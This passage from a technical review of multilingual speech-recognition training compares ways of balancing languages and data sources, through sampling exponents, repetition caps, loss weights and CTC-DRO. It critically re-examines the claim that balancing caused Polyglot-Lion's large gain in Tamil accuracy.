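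A third method limits repetition directly. Developers of multilingual text models sometimes give every language an equal share until its data would repeat more than a set number of times, and divide what is left among the others. In the example, a limit of four passes gives Tamil 400 hours, or 3% of training, and English and Mandarin 6,100 hours each. The limit is most useful in long training runs. Training for three times as long at β = 0.5 increases the number of passes through the Tamil data from eight to 24, but with the limit it stays at four. However, Tamil's share then falls as training goes on, so the network could start to favour the larger languages again.

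The balance can also change during training. *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) raised the temperature from 1 to 5 (lowering β from 1 to 0.2) over the first five passes, then held it there. Large languages dominate at first, when the network has most to learn from them, and the small languages' data is repeated heavily only later. Compared with a fixed temperature of 5, this improved translation for large languages such as French and German and, to the researchers' surprise, for some of the smallest. Speech developers could use the same schedule, though Kannan and colleagues' results suggest they would need to watch for overfitting in the later passes.

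### Balancing sources and related languages

Two languages with equal hours may have very different recordings. One may have thousands of speakers on noisy phones, and the other a single person reading scripture. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, therefore balanced Meta's training data twice, once between languages within each source and once between sources. If $N_s$ is the total amount of data in source $s$ and $n_{s,\ell}$ the amount in language $\ell$ within it, the language's overall share is

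$$p_\ell = \sum_s \frac{N_s^{\,\beta_S}}{\sum_r N_r^{\,\beta_S}} \cdot \frac{n_{s,\ell}^{\,\beta_L}}{\sum_k n_{s,k}^{\,\beta_L}}$$

The first fraction is the source's share of training and the second is the language's share of that source. For pretraining on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, Keren and colleagues set both exponents to 0.5. For the final recognisers, they kept the source exponent at 0.5 but lowered the language exponent to 0.25.

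Equal shares at both levels gave the lowest error rates on low-resource languages. The researchers attribute much of that advantage to the MMS recordings, which cover most of the languages but are clean and have only a handful of speakers in each. Equal shares increased the influence of these recordings, and errors rose on noisier recordings from other sources. They used a more moderate setting as a compromise between accuracy on low-resource languages and accuracy on noisy recordings.

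With two levels, a language's share of training depends on how its data is grouped into sources as well as on the amount of data. Suppose one source has 10,000 hours of English and a second has 100 hours of Tamil. At a source exponent of 0.5, Tamil gets 9% of training. Now suppose the second source has 10,000 hours, divided equally among Tamil and 99 other languages. Each source gets half of training, and Tamil gets a hundredth of the second source's half, or 0.5%. The same 100 hours of Tamil get a share 18 times as large in the first case as in the second.

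A similar problem arises within a language when developers add computer-generated speech. For fine-tuning, Kuzmenko and colleagues had 864 hours of real Kyrgyz speech and 6,415 hours of synthetic speech generated from text. If they had only balanced the languages, 88% of the Kyrgyz in training would have been synthetic. They therefore also weighted the kinds of recording within each language to limit the share of synthetic speech. They credit this with a further gain on natural speech in Kazakh and Kyrgyz, but not in Uzbek, for which they had no synthetic recordings.

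In pretraining, Kuzmenko and colleagues had the opposite difficulty, with too many languages to balance one by one. Their audio contained more than 70, some so rare that any weight would have been a guess and heavy repetition would have invited overfitting. They decided to balance the corpus's five groups of languages instead. To form the groups, they counted how often each pair of languages occurred in the same recording and divided by the square root of the product of the two languages' own counts:

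$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

The division stops a very common language from appearing related to everything. If two languages occur 100 times each and 50 times together, $w_{ij}$ is 0.5. If one of them occurs a million times instead, and they still occur together 50 times, $w_{ij}$ falls to 0.005. A clustering program then grouped the languages using these values. For the released model, Kuzmenko and colleagues raised the Central Asian group from 8% of training to 25% and cut the two largest groups, one from 60% to 50% and the other from 27% to 15%.

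The groups reflect which languages people mix or publish together, which may not match how similar the languages sound. Group weights also don't change the proportions within a group, so a rare language in the Central Asian group appears in training about three times as often as before, while a rare language in the same group as Russian appears less often.

### Weighting the loss

Another way to rebalance is to leave the sampling alone and multiply each language's loss by a weight $w_\ell$:

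$$L(\theta) = \sum_\ell p_\ell\, w_\ell\, L_\ell(\theta)$$

Only the product $p_\ell w_\ell$ affects the average, so the right weights reproduce any set of shares. To imitate equal shares in the three-language example under natural sampling, the weights would be 0.42 for English, 1.7 for Mandarin and 42 for Tamil, the same numbers as the passes at β = 0. Training would still use every English and Tamil recording once, but each Tamil recording would have 42 times its usual effect on the network. Progress can be less steady because, with 256 segments per step, one step in eight would contain no Tamil and others would contain several heavily weighted recordings.

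#### Galician

Loss weights are also useful when the training data is already balanced but the base model is not. Piñeiro-Martín, García-Mateo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Cross-entropy for Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, tested this on Galician, a language of north-western Spain closely related to Portuguese. They fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on 12 hours each of Galician, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German and English. Whisper had learned far less Galician than the other five languages in its original training, so they gave Galician's loss extra weight.

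In the simplest version, the weight was 1 for the first 4,000 steps, then jumped to 4 and rose gradually to 5 by step 8,000. Some runs also included copies of the Galician recordings with altered speed, pitch and volume and with added noise. In the last run in the table, the weight depended on how Galician's loss compared with the average loss in the other languages. It was usually the larger of 1.5 and the ratio of the two losses.

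| Word error rate | Galician | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | 41.2% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no extra weight | 22.6% | 11.5% |
| With extra weight | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| With altered copies | 21.8% | 11.3% |
| With altered copies and rising weight | 21.1% | 11.5% |
| With altered copies and weight set by loss | 21.6% | 11.2% |

Piñeiro-Martín and colleagues report that their approach cut Whisper's error rate in Galician by 49%. Most of that came from fine-tuning on 12 hours of Galician, which lowered the rate by 18.6 points. Giving Galician extra weight in the loss and adding altered copies of its recordings together lowered it by another 1.5 points. The altered copies are a form of upsampling, since they doubled the amount of Galician and raised its share of the training data from 17% to 29%. The test was an hour and a half long, so differences of about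 one point could be partly chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that loss weights can help a little, and much stronger evidence that fine-tuning on the language helps.

#### Weights that follow the errors

With fixed weights, developers have to guess in advance which languages will need help. They can instead base the weights on measured errors. *Anuvani-LID* does this for individual examples, multiplying each one's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct language. With $\gamma = 2$, an example keeps 1% of its loss if $p$ is 90% and 64% if $p$ is 20%. The method works alongside sampling, which controls how often each language comes up.

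To adjust weights for whole languages, researchers have tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Its aim is to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average. Each group $g$, here a language, has a weight $q_g$, and after each round of training the software multiplies the weight by an amount that grows with the group's loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta L_h)}$$

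where η sets the speed of adjustment. If one language has the highest loss round after round, its weight keeps growing until it has nearly everything. That makes sense only if a high loss means that the language needs more training.

In speech recognition, a high training loss often doesn't mean that a language needs more weight in training, as *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper studies models that choose a character or a blank for each short slice of sound. Their usual training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), tends to be higher for long recordings because they contain more slices. Group DRO gives more weight to languages with higher loss. Spanish recordings in the paper's data were often long, so Spanish got a large weight even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Some languages also have noisier recordings, whose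 loss stays high however long the model trains.

CTC-DRO changes the method in two ways. It compares losses on batches with about the same total duration of audio, roughly 50 seconds, and it slows the growth of weights that are already large:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\left(\dfrac{\eta L_g}{q_g+\alpha}\right)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\left(\dfrac{\eta L_h}{q_h+\alpha}\right)}$$

α controls the strength of the brake. If the losses stay constant, each language's weight $q_g$ settles where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to its loss. For example, with α = 0.1 and three languages whose losses are 4, 2 and 2, the weights settle at 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, whereas group DRO would eventually give the first language all the weight.

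Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two of Meta's pretrained encoders, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of speech per language. For two of the sets, they also fine-tuned the encoders on larger amounts of speech that differed between languages. The table gives the character error rate in the worst-performing language for three of the 14 combinations of encoder and training data.

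| Encoder and data | Worst language without reweighting | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, one hour each | Japanese | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| XLS-R, one hour each | Japanese | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| XLS-R, unequal hours | Cantonese | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% |

CTC-DRO lowered the worst error rate in all 14 combinations and gave the best average in 13, while group DRO made the average worse every time. When Bartelds and colleagues removed the brake from the MMS model in the first row, the average error rate over the six languages rose from 24.3% to 97.9%.

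The Japanese results also show that equal hours don't produce equal accuracy, so hours alone can't identify every language that needs help. Even the improved models get more than half of the characters wrong in these languages. With 18 languages of one hour each, the worst error rate fell by only about 9% in relative terms. The comparison may favour CTC-DRO slightly, because Bartelds and colleagues saved the version of each reweighted model that most improved the worst language on a development set, but chose the ordinary models by overall loss.

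A newer method uses a language model to choose the training data. In *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization*, Qian, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on 50 hours of speech in each of 12 languages. After each round, software sorted the recogniser's mistakes into confused sounds, wrong word endings, and wrong or missing function words. The language model used this analysis to set how much of each language to use next, how to select recordings and which tokens to emphasise.

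With 1,200 hours of training in every case, the average error rate was 23.9% when training went through all the data twice, 22.5% when recordings were chosen at random in each round, and 19.4% when the language model made the choices. Random selection doesn't favour any language, so its 1.4-point advantage over the full data suggests how much results can vary for reasons unrelated to balance. The language model's choices lowered the error rate by a further 3.1 points, but they combined decisions about languages, recordings and tokens, so the share that came from rebalancing the languages is unknown. When the language model chose more often, 100 hours at a time instead of 300, the average rose to 21.1%, and the error rate in Belarusian, already the highest of the 12 languages, rose from 66.2% to 75.9%.

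## The Singapore experiment behind the Tamil claim

The best-known evidence that balancing can greatly improve Tamil recognition comes from Polyglot-Lion, a pair of speech recognisers for Singapore that Dang and Ngo released in March 2026. They fine-tuned both sizes of Qwen3-ASR on 783 hours of recordings, giving English, Mandarin, Tamil and Malay equal shares of training. On the Tamil part of Common Voice, the larger model's word error rate fell from 139.96% to 39.19%.

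That is a very large improvement, but equal shares can't explain it, because Tamil made up a quarter of the recordings both before and after Dang and Ngo balanced them.

### Training and results

The recordings came from twelve collections, each of which also supplied a test set. Dang and Ngo discarded recordings longer than 30 seconds, lowercased the transcripts and removed punctuation. They trained both models on 32 recordings per step. The table gives CER for Mandarin and WER for the other languages.

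| Test | 1.7B model before | 1.7B model after | 0.6B model before | 0.6B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, LibriSpeech | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| English, National Speech Corpus | 6.2% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Mandarin, Common Voice | 7.5% | 4.9% | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Mandarin, AISHELL-1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Mandarin, AISHELL-3 | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Mandarin, FLEURS | 9.3% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
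| Tamil, Common Voice | 140.0% | 39.2% | 121.1% | 42.2% |
| Tamil, SLR65 | 134.6% | 19.8% | 127.0% | 23.1% |
| Tamil, SLR127 | 144.5% | 26.8% | 129.1% | 28.1% |
| Tamil, FLEURS | 147.2% | 37.3% | 130.1% | 37.7% |
| Malay, Mesolitica | 39.0% | 21.5% | 47.3% | 24.3% |
| Malay, FLEURS | 10.9% | 10.0% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

The larger model's average over the twelve tests fell from 53.8% to 14.9%, and the four Tamil tests account for 95% of that drop. The new average is close to the 14.3% of MERaLiON-2, which has six times as many weights. MERaLiON-2 is still better in Tamil, where it averages 25.5% and the larger Polyglot-Lion 30.8%, but Polyglot-Lion offsets most of that gap with lower averages in Mandarin and Malay. Dang and Ngo put the cost of training at $81 for Polyglot-Lion and $18,862 for MERaLiON-2, although the $81 doesn't include what Alibaba had spent on pretraining Qwen3-ASR.

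Dang and Ngo credit the balancing. They write that comparing Polyglot-Lion with the unmodified base models "isolates the contribution of our balanced fine-tuning recipe", and they call upsampling "a simple yet highly effective remedy for severe cross-lingual data imbalance". They also conclude that balancing does not harm high-resource languages, since accuracy in English and Mandarin did not fall.

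But Polyglot-Lion had both balanced training and 216 hours of transcribed Tamil that the base model had not been trained on. Dang and Ngo did not fine-tune a model on the same recordings without balancing them, so their results can't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of the added Tamil data.

### What balancing did to the shares

The algorithm counts recordings, not hours. It first balances the collections within each language, copying the smaller ones until they all match the largest. It then balances the languages in the same way. If $N_{\ell,k}$ is the number of recordings in collection $k$ of language $\ell$, the two targets are

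$$N_\ell^{*} = \max_k N_{\ell,k}, \qquad N^{**} = \max_\ell N_\ell^{*}$$

The largest Tamil collection, SLR127, has 69,575 training recordings, and the smallest, FLEURS, has 2,366. To bring FLEURS up to the same size, the software makes 30 copies of its recordings, which gives 70,980, and discards 1,405 at random.

The published pseudocode is ambiguous about how many recordings each language ends up with. Tamil's four collections, with 69,575 recordings each, should add up to 278,300, but the pseudocode gives the size of the combined set as 69,575. If the software trims each combined set to the stated size, every language ends up with 120,098 recordings, the size of the largest single collection (AISHELL-1, in Mandarin). If it keeps everything, every language ends up with 480,392. Dang and Ngo say the number of steps per pass increases modestly. Neither reading fits that well, because trimming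 would make a pass almost exactly as long as before and keeping everything would make it four times as long.

The languages' shares come out the same either way.

| Language | Recordings | Share of recordings before | Share of recordings after | Share of hours before | Share of hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 128,539 | 26.8% | 25% | 31.7% | 26% |
| Mandarin | 209,753 | 43.8% | 25% | 33.2% | 17% |
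| Tamil | 120,554 | 25.1% | 25% | 27.5% | 23% |
| Malay | 20,518 | 4.3% | 25% | 7.5% | 33% |

The last column is estimated from the average recording length in each collection. Tamil compares less favorably by that estimate, mainly because the Malay recordings are long.

Balancing the languages therefore shifted training from Mandarin to Malay and barely changed Tamil's share. If Dang and Ngo had used the original mix of recordings for the same number of steps, the model would have trained on slightly more Tamil. Training on less Mandarin might have helped Tamil indirectly by leaving it more of the model's capacity, but it is hard to see how that could lower the WER by 100 points.

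Dang and Ngo know that Tamil was not short of recordings, and they say the real imbalance lies in the base model's pretraining. But giving Tamil a quarter of the training does not correct that imbalance, because Tamil would have had a quarter anyway. To make up for weak pretraining, they would have had to give Tamil more than its natural share of the training or more weight in the loss, as Piñeiro-Martín and colleagues did for Galician.

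Balancing the collections did change the mix of Tamil recordings used in training. SLR127's share fell from 58% to 25%, and Common Voice's from 37% to 25%. The combined share of the two small collections, SLR65 and FLEURS, rose from 5% to 50%. If each language had 120,098 recordings, one pass through the training data would use each Tamil FLEURS recording about 13 times and leave out more than half of SLR127. If each had 480,392, it would use each Tamil FLEURS recording about 51 times.

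Without a run that kept the original mix, there is no way to tell whether the new one helped or hurt. But it is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement, because WER on SLR127 fell by 118 points, more than on any other Tamil test, even though SLR127's share of the Tamil data fell by more than half.

### What Tamil recordings could do without balancing

A simpler explanation is that the 216 hours of Tamil taught Qwen3-ASR to write a language it doesn't support. Other researchers have seen similar improvements without balancing the languages.

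The closest comparison is by Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, who fine-tuned 24 models, including both sizes of Qwen3-ASR, on 50 low-resource languages. Tamil is not among them, and Finnish is the only one that Qwen3-ASR supports. Each language had at most 1,000 recordings, and the whole set came to 82 hours. The average CER fell from 59.3% to 16.6% for the larger Qwen3-ASR model and from 60.9% to 18.2% for the smaller. (Zolkepli counts no more errors in a recording than it has characters, so these rates can't exceed 100%.)

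A limit of 1,000 recordings is a mild form of balancing, but Zolkepli also fine-tuned the smaller model on each language separately, which leaves nothing to balance. These 50 models averaged a CER 2.8 points lower than the model trained on all the languages together. Only eight languages did better in the joint model. Part of the advantage came from choosing the best stopping point for each language, but when Zolkepli compared the models after the final pass, the separate ones were still ahead, with a CER of 15.9% against 18.3% for the joint model.

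Much of the improvement seems to come from the first few recordings. Training on only 25 recordings per language, about two hours of speech in total, cut the smaller model's average CER from 60.9% to 39.3%. Many models had been writing languages that don't use the Latin alphabet in the wrong script, and after one pass through the full training set, 13 of them used the right script in every recording. If Qwen3-ASR's failure in Tamil was of this kind, a small part of Dang and Ngo's Tamil data would have fixed much of it.

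*Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a different model. Before fine-tuning, the small version of Whisper had a WER of 201% and a CER of 191% in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Fine-tuning on Assamese lowered the CER to 13%.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Tamil itself in *LoASR-Bench*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an older Alibaba model, on Common Voice recordings and describe no balancing step. The model's WER in Tamil fell from 305% to 63%. This is weaker evidence because some of the benchmark's other results are odd. For example, the same model had a WER of 46% in Malayalam after training on one hour of the language, better than its Tamil result after 233 hours.

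The starting point also makes Polyglot-Lion's improvement look larger than it is. Of the 101 points gained on Common Voice, about 40 only bring the model up to the level of a blank transcript, and the other 61 make it more useful.

The unmodified model might also have scored better if the prompt had named the language. Zolkepli found that doing this, without any training, lowered the average CER of both Qwen3-ASR models by eight or nine points, and recommends scoring an untouched model with and without the language named. Dang and Ngo report only one score per test for each base model. Naming Tamil would probably not have brought the model's score anywhere near 39%, but it would have made the comparison fairer.

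### Malay, where balancing could have mattered

Balancing raised Malay's share of the recordings almost sixfold, so Malay is the language it is most likely to have helped. The larger model's WER fell from 39.0% to 21.5% on Mesolitica, a collection of Malaysian speech, and from 10.9% to 10.0% on FLEURS.

Even so, the large gain on Mesolitica may owe a good deal to training on the same kind of speech, rather than to balancing. The training data included 49 hours of Mesolitica recordings, which would have prepared the model for the Mesolitica test whatever their share of the data. A separate experiment by Zolkepli shows how much such a match can matter. Two Qwen3-ASR models were trained on 60 hours of call-centre speech in Malay and English, with some Mandarin, and tested on twelve kinds of Malaysian speech, from phone calls to singing. The larger model did not improve (its CER went from 8.6%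 to 8.7%), and the smaller one got worse (from 11.4% to 14.2%). So more training on Malay does not automatically help a model that already supports it.

### Whether other languages paid for it

Dang and Ngo present the English and Mandarin results as evidence that balancing does not harm accuracy in either language. The results are encouraging, since Mandarin's share of the recordings fell from 44% to 25% and its error rates still fell slightly. But all six tests come from collections that also supplied training data, so the model could have adapted to their subjects, microphones and spelling habits. The tests could therefore miss a drop in accuracy on other English or Mandarin speech.

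One of Zolkepli's models, the smallest version of Whisper, shows such a loss. Between the second and tenth passes through the call-centre recordings, its error rate on held-out calls fell from 39.7% to 30.9%, but its error rate on the broader Malaysian test rose from 28.4% to 36.6%.

Some of the improvement in English and Mandarin may also come from formatting. Alibaba's published scores for Qwen3-ASR differ from those Dang and Ngo measured for the same model.

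| Test | Unmodified model, measured by Alibaba | Unmodified model, measured by Dang and Ngo | Polyglot-Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, LibriSpeech | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Mandarin, Common Voice | 5.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Mandarin, FLEURS | 2.4% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Malay, FLEURS | 10.4% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

The gap is widest on Mandarin FLEURS, where the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* gives an error rate about a quarter of Dang and Ngo's. The two teams probably standardised the text differently before scoring, for example in how they handled numbers, though different settings or test versions could also contribute. If most of the 9.3% comes from writing conventions, fine-tuning can lower it by teaching the model the conventions of the reference transcripts, without improving its speech recognition. Dang and Ngo scored both models the same way, so their comparison is consistent, but changes of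 a point or less are weak evidence of whether the model got better at recognising English or Mandarin speech.

The fine-tuning is most likely to have reduced accuracy in languages that Dang and Ngo did not test. Of the 30 languages that Qwen3-ASR supports, only English, Mandarin and Malay were in both the training and the tests. The model got no further training in the other 27, including Hindi, Spanish and Arabic, to help it retain them. When Zolkepli fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-ASR model on the 50 low-resource languages, its CER rose by 9.4 points in English, Spanish, French and German, none of which were in the training set. Losing accuracy in other languages may not matter for a product meant only for Singapore's official languages, but it is a drawback of the method.

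Dang and Ngo also cite "Zhou et al. (2022)" for the claim that balancing helps low-resource languages without harming the others. The entry in their reference list is a conference paper by Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2023), *Towards Improving the Expressiveness of Singing Voice Synthesis*, which uses a language model's representation of the lyrics to make a synthetic voice more expressive. The paper does not support the claim, since it has nothing to do with speech recognition or balancing languages. Dang and Ngo may have meant to cite a different one.

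### What would settle the question

Polyglot-Lion shows that two days of training on one graphics processor, with a few hundred hours of public recordings, can turn a small model that is useless in Tamil into one that gets most Tamil words right. This can be done without a measurable loss on familiar kinds of English and Mandarin. Both results are valuable to anyone who needs a Tamil recogniser and can't afford to train one from scratch.

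To find out what balancing contributed, Dang and Ngo could fine-tune the same base model four times on the same recordings for the same number of steps.

| Run | Tamil's share | Malay's share | Collections within each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 25.1% | 4.3% | original proportions |
| Balanced collections | 25.1% | 4.3% | equal |
| Balanced languages | 25% | 25% | original proportions |
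| Both, as in Polyglot-Lion | 25% | 25% | equal |

If new recordings explain the Tamil gain, all four runs should have similar error rates in Tamil. Any benefit from balancing the languages should appear as a lower Malay error rate in the runs where Malay makes up 25% of the training than in those where it makes up 4.3%. Doing each run three times would show how much the results vary by chance, and at Dang and Ngo's estimate of $81 a run, all twelve would cost less than $1,000. The tests should include English and Mandarin speech from collections not used in training, as well as the base model's other 27 languages.

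These runs still wouldn't show whether balancing can help Tamil when Tamil is scarce. To test that, the researchers would have to cut the Tamil data, for instance to a random tenth of the recordings, which would leave about 12,000, or 3% of the total. They could train one model on this reduced set with natural sampling and another with Tamil upsampled to a quarter of the training. They could then train a third with Tamil at the same quarter share, but using all 120,554 Tamil recordings. The difference between the first two models would measure the effect of repeating the same Tamil recordings, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of adding new ones.

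## Experiments that compare balanced with unbalanced training

Dang and Ngo did not train an unbalanced version of Polyglot-Lion, but other researchers have trained a single recogniser several times on the same recordings, changing how often each language appears. Balancing usually reduces errors in small languages, by anything from almost nothing to more than half. Large languages sometimes lose accuracy, and because their error rates are lower, the loss can be as large in relative terms as the small languages' gain. The biggest improvement from a change in sampling alone is 22 points of WER, in Urdu, and most are under five points, whereas Polyglot-Lion's WER in Tamil fell by 100 points or more.

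### Seven settings for more than a thousand languages

Keren and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons to choose the settings for Meta's Omnilingual ASR. They trained a recogniser with a billion weights seven times, for 200,000 steps each, changing only the sampling exponents for sources and for languages within each source. An exponent of 1 means natural sampling, and 0 means equal shares. The table gives character error rates, and the last column comes from audiobooks in eight large European languages.

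| Source exponent | Language exponent | Under 10 hours | 10 to 50 hours | Over 50 hours | Eight European languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.40% | 8.09% | 6.75% | 3.20% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 24.38% | 7.63% | 6.60% | 3.32% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23.79% | 8.37% | 6.50% | 3.20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.42% | 8.08% | 6.54% | 3.26% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23.09% | 7.86% | 6.54% | 3.32% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23.23% | 8.70% | 6.80% | 3.25% |
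| 0 | 0 | 21.14% | 6.12% | 6.28% | 3.86% |

Equal shares at both levels cut errors by a fifth in low-resource languages (those with under 10 hours). The average error rate in high-resource languages (over 50 hours) also fell, from 6.75% to 6.28%, but the model made a fifth more errors in the eight European languages. The high-resource average can improve despite these losses because it counts each language equally and the group is large, with about 250 languages in Meta's final evaluation. Most of them presumably have far less data than English or German, so equal shares give them more training, and their gains outweigh the losses of a few very large languages in the average. Equalising the sources probably also reduced the share of audiobooks in training, which could explain some of the extra errors on an audiobook test.

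The change from natural to equal shares affects both sources and languages, so it overstates the effect of balancing the languages alone. Three of the runs kept the source exponent at 0.5 while lowering the language exponent from 0.75 to 0.25. CER in low-resource languages fell from 23.79% to 23.09%, a relative decrease of 3%, and CER on the European audiobooks rose from 3.20% to 3.32%, a relative increase of 4%. Most of the larger gain from moving to equal shares must therefore come from balancing the sources or from the extreme settings. No run equalised the languages while leaving the sources in their natural proportions, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

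Keren and colleagues chose settings of 0.5 for sources and 0.25 for languages because equal shares improved results on the clean MMS recordings but worsened them on noisier ones. Compared with the chosen settings, equal shares lowered CER from 6.05% to 4.47% on MMS, but raised it from 16.42% to 17.73% on Common Voice and from 25.41% to 27.55% on Babel, a noisier collection.

Another experiment shows why they were wary of relying on MMS. A model trained only on MMS had a CER of 35.7% on FLEURS, while one trained on all their main sources except FLEURS had 21.0%. The chosen setting keeps more than half of the improvement in low-resource languages and worsens results on the European audiobooks by only 0.12 points.

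Dravidian languages, the family that includes Tamil, gained little. Their average CER fell from 14.08% with natural sampling to 13.16% with equal shares, and to 13.73% at the chosen setting. The relative drop of 7% with equal shares was the smallest among the 15 groups into which Keren and colleagues sorted the languages. Indo-European languages improved by 24% and those of North America by 39%. The 95% confidence intervals for the Dravidian averages extend 6.7 to 8.8 points either side, far more than the change. Much of that width reflects differences between Dravidian languages, so a small, consistent gain is possible, but the averages aren't enough to establish one. They also don't include a separate result for Tamil. Tamil probably has more transcribed speech than many smaller Dravidian languages, in which case equal shares would have helped it less.

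### Uzbek and English in GigaAM

Kuzmenko and colleagues compared three ways of sampling the recordings for fine-tuning GigaAM Multilingual. Language-balanced sampling gave each of the five languages a fifth of the training. Domain-aware sampling also limited synthetic speech within each language. Each cell shows WER on FLEURS, then WER on the company's recordings of more natural speech.

| Language | Natural share of hours | Natural sampling | Language-balanced | Domain-aware |
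|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 8.7% / – | 10.8% / – | 9.4% / – |
| Russian | 12% | 3.2% / 6.0% | 3.1% / 6.2% | 3.0% / 6.0% |
| Kazakh | 20% | 4.7% / 18.0% | 4.4% / 17.4% | 4.4% / 15.8% |
| Kyrgyz | 14% | 5.9% / 11.4% | 5.6% / 11.2% | 5.5% / 9.8% |
| Uzbek | 1% | 10.4% / 15.5% | 7.0% / 12.8% | 7.3% / 12.7% |

Uzbek gained most from language balancing, as expected given its small share of the data. It had 585 of about 50,000 hours, and balancing raised that share roughly 17-fold. WER fell by a third on FLEURS and Common Voice (from 13.0% to 8.9% on the latter) and by a sixth on natural speech. Chance is an unlikely explanation because WER fell on all three tests.

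English lost some accuracy in exchange. Kuzmenko and colleagues call this "only a marginal regression", but WER on FLEURS rose from 8.7% to 10.8%, about a quarter more errors. On Common Voice it rose less, from 19.6% to 21.1%, or 8% more errors. Whether that counts as marginal depends on the product. A company that wants to recognise Central Asian languages may find the trade worthwhile, but a developer with many English users would probably object to the extra error in every 48 words seen on FLEURS.

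Kazakh is a useful comparison for Tamil in Polyglot-Lion because its share of the training hours was about a fifth both before and after balancing. Its WER still fell on all three tests, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Kazakh is related to Kyrgyz and Uzbek, so it may have benefited from their larger shares. A language can therefore gain from balancing even if its own share doesn't change, but Kazakh's gain was much smaller than Tamil's.

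For natural speech in Kyrgyz, the kind of recording mattered more than the language balance. Balancing the languages lowered WER by 0.2 points, and also controlling the mix of recordings within each language (domain-aware training) lowered it by another 1.4. In Kazakh, the gains were 0.6 and 1.6 points. The domain-aware figures come from the released model, whose encoder was pretrained with extra Central Asian speech. The comparison is therefore fair only if the other two runs started from the same encoder, which they presumably did.

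#### Rebalancing the pretraining

Kuzmenko and colleagues also pretrained the encoder with four different mixes of their five language groups, then fine-tuned each version in the same way. The table gives the shares of the three largest groups. Each WER is an average over the available tests.

| Shares of Russian's, English's and Central Asian groups | Russian | English | Kyrgyz | Kazakh | Uzbek |
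|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 27%, 8% (natural) | 4.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| 60%, 20%, 10% | 4.6% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| 50%, 15%, 25% (released) | 4.7% | 15.4% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| 40%, 25%, 25% | 4.9% | 14.6% | 8.7% | 11.6% | 9.8% |

Tripling the Central Asian languages' share of training cut errors in those languages by 7% to 10% and raised English errors by 7%. Judging by the batch size, training used each Central Asian recording between eight and nine times instead of nearly three, and the repetition did no obvious harm.

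The last two rows give the Central Asian group the same share but divide the rest differently. Moving ten points of share from Russian's group to English's recovered most of the English loss and worsened results for the other four languages by only 0.1 or 0.2 points each. Kuzmenko and colleagues released the version that was best for Central Asia, since that was their goal, but the comparison suggests that which large language's share is cut matters almost as much as how far the small languages' shares are raised.

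### When the recogniser already knows the language

An older experiment shows that balancing can fix a problem that is better fixed by giving the model a label for the language being spoken. Kannan and colleagues tested upsampling on their recogniser for nine Indian languages, with and without such a label added to the sound measurements. The table gives WERs for five of the languages, from the most data to the least.

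| Model | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil | Kannada | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 18.5% | 26.2% | 40.1% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| No label, with upsampling | 22.3% | 29.8% | 37.7% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| Label | 16.0% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| Label, with upsampling | 16.2% | 17.8% | 22.9% | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| Label and adapters | 15.9% | 17.1% | 21.6% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| A separate model for each language | 16.1% | 21.3% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 27.4% |

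Without the label, upsampling improved recognition for seven of the nine languages, including Urdu by 22 points and Tamil by 2.4. It made recognition worse for the two largest languages, with 21% more errors in Hindi and 14% more in Marathi.

The label alone did far more, lowering Tamil WER by 18 points and Urdu WER by 53, and it also helped Hindi and Marathi. Once the model had the label, upsampling no longer improved any language by more than 0.1 points, and overfitting clearly reduced accuracy on Kannada and Urdu. Even at their best point in training, accuracy on the upsampled languages was no better than with the label alone.

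The label mattered so much because the recordings were short requests to Google, often made up of names and English words, such as "train bangalore", that could come from a speaker of any of the nine languages. About three-quarters of the Bengali test recordings contained only such words, and the unlabelled model transcribed 44% of these correctly except that it used the wrong script. It tended to choose Hindi, the most common language in training. Upsampling made the model less likely to choose Hindi, but it still had to guess the language unless it was given the label.

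Kannan and colleagues suggest that the label also lets the model learn separate features for each language where needed. Training it on more Kannada then helps little, because the model already devotes enough capacity to Kannada.

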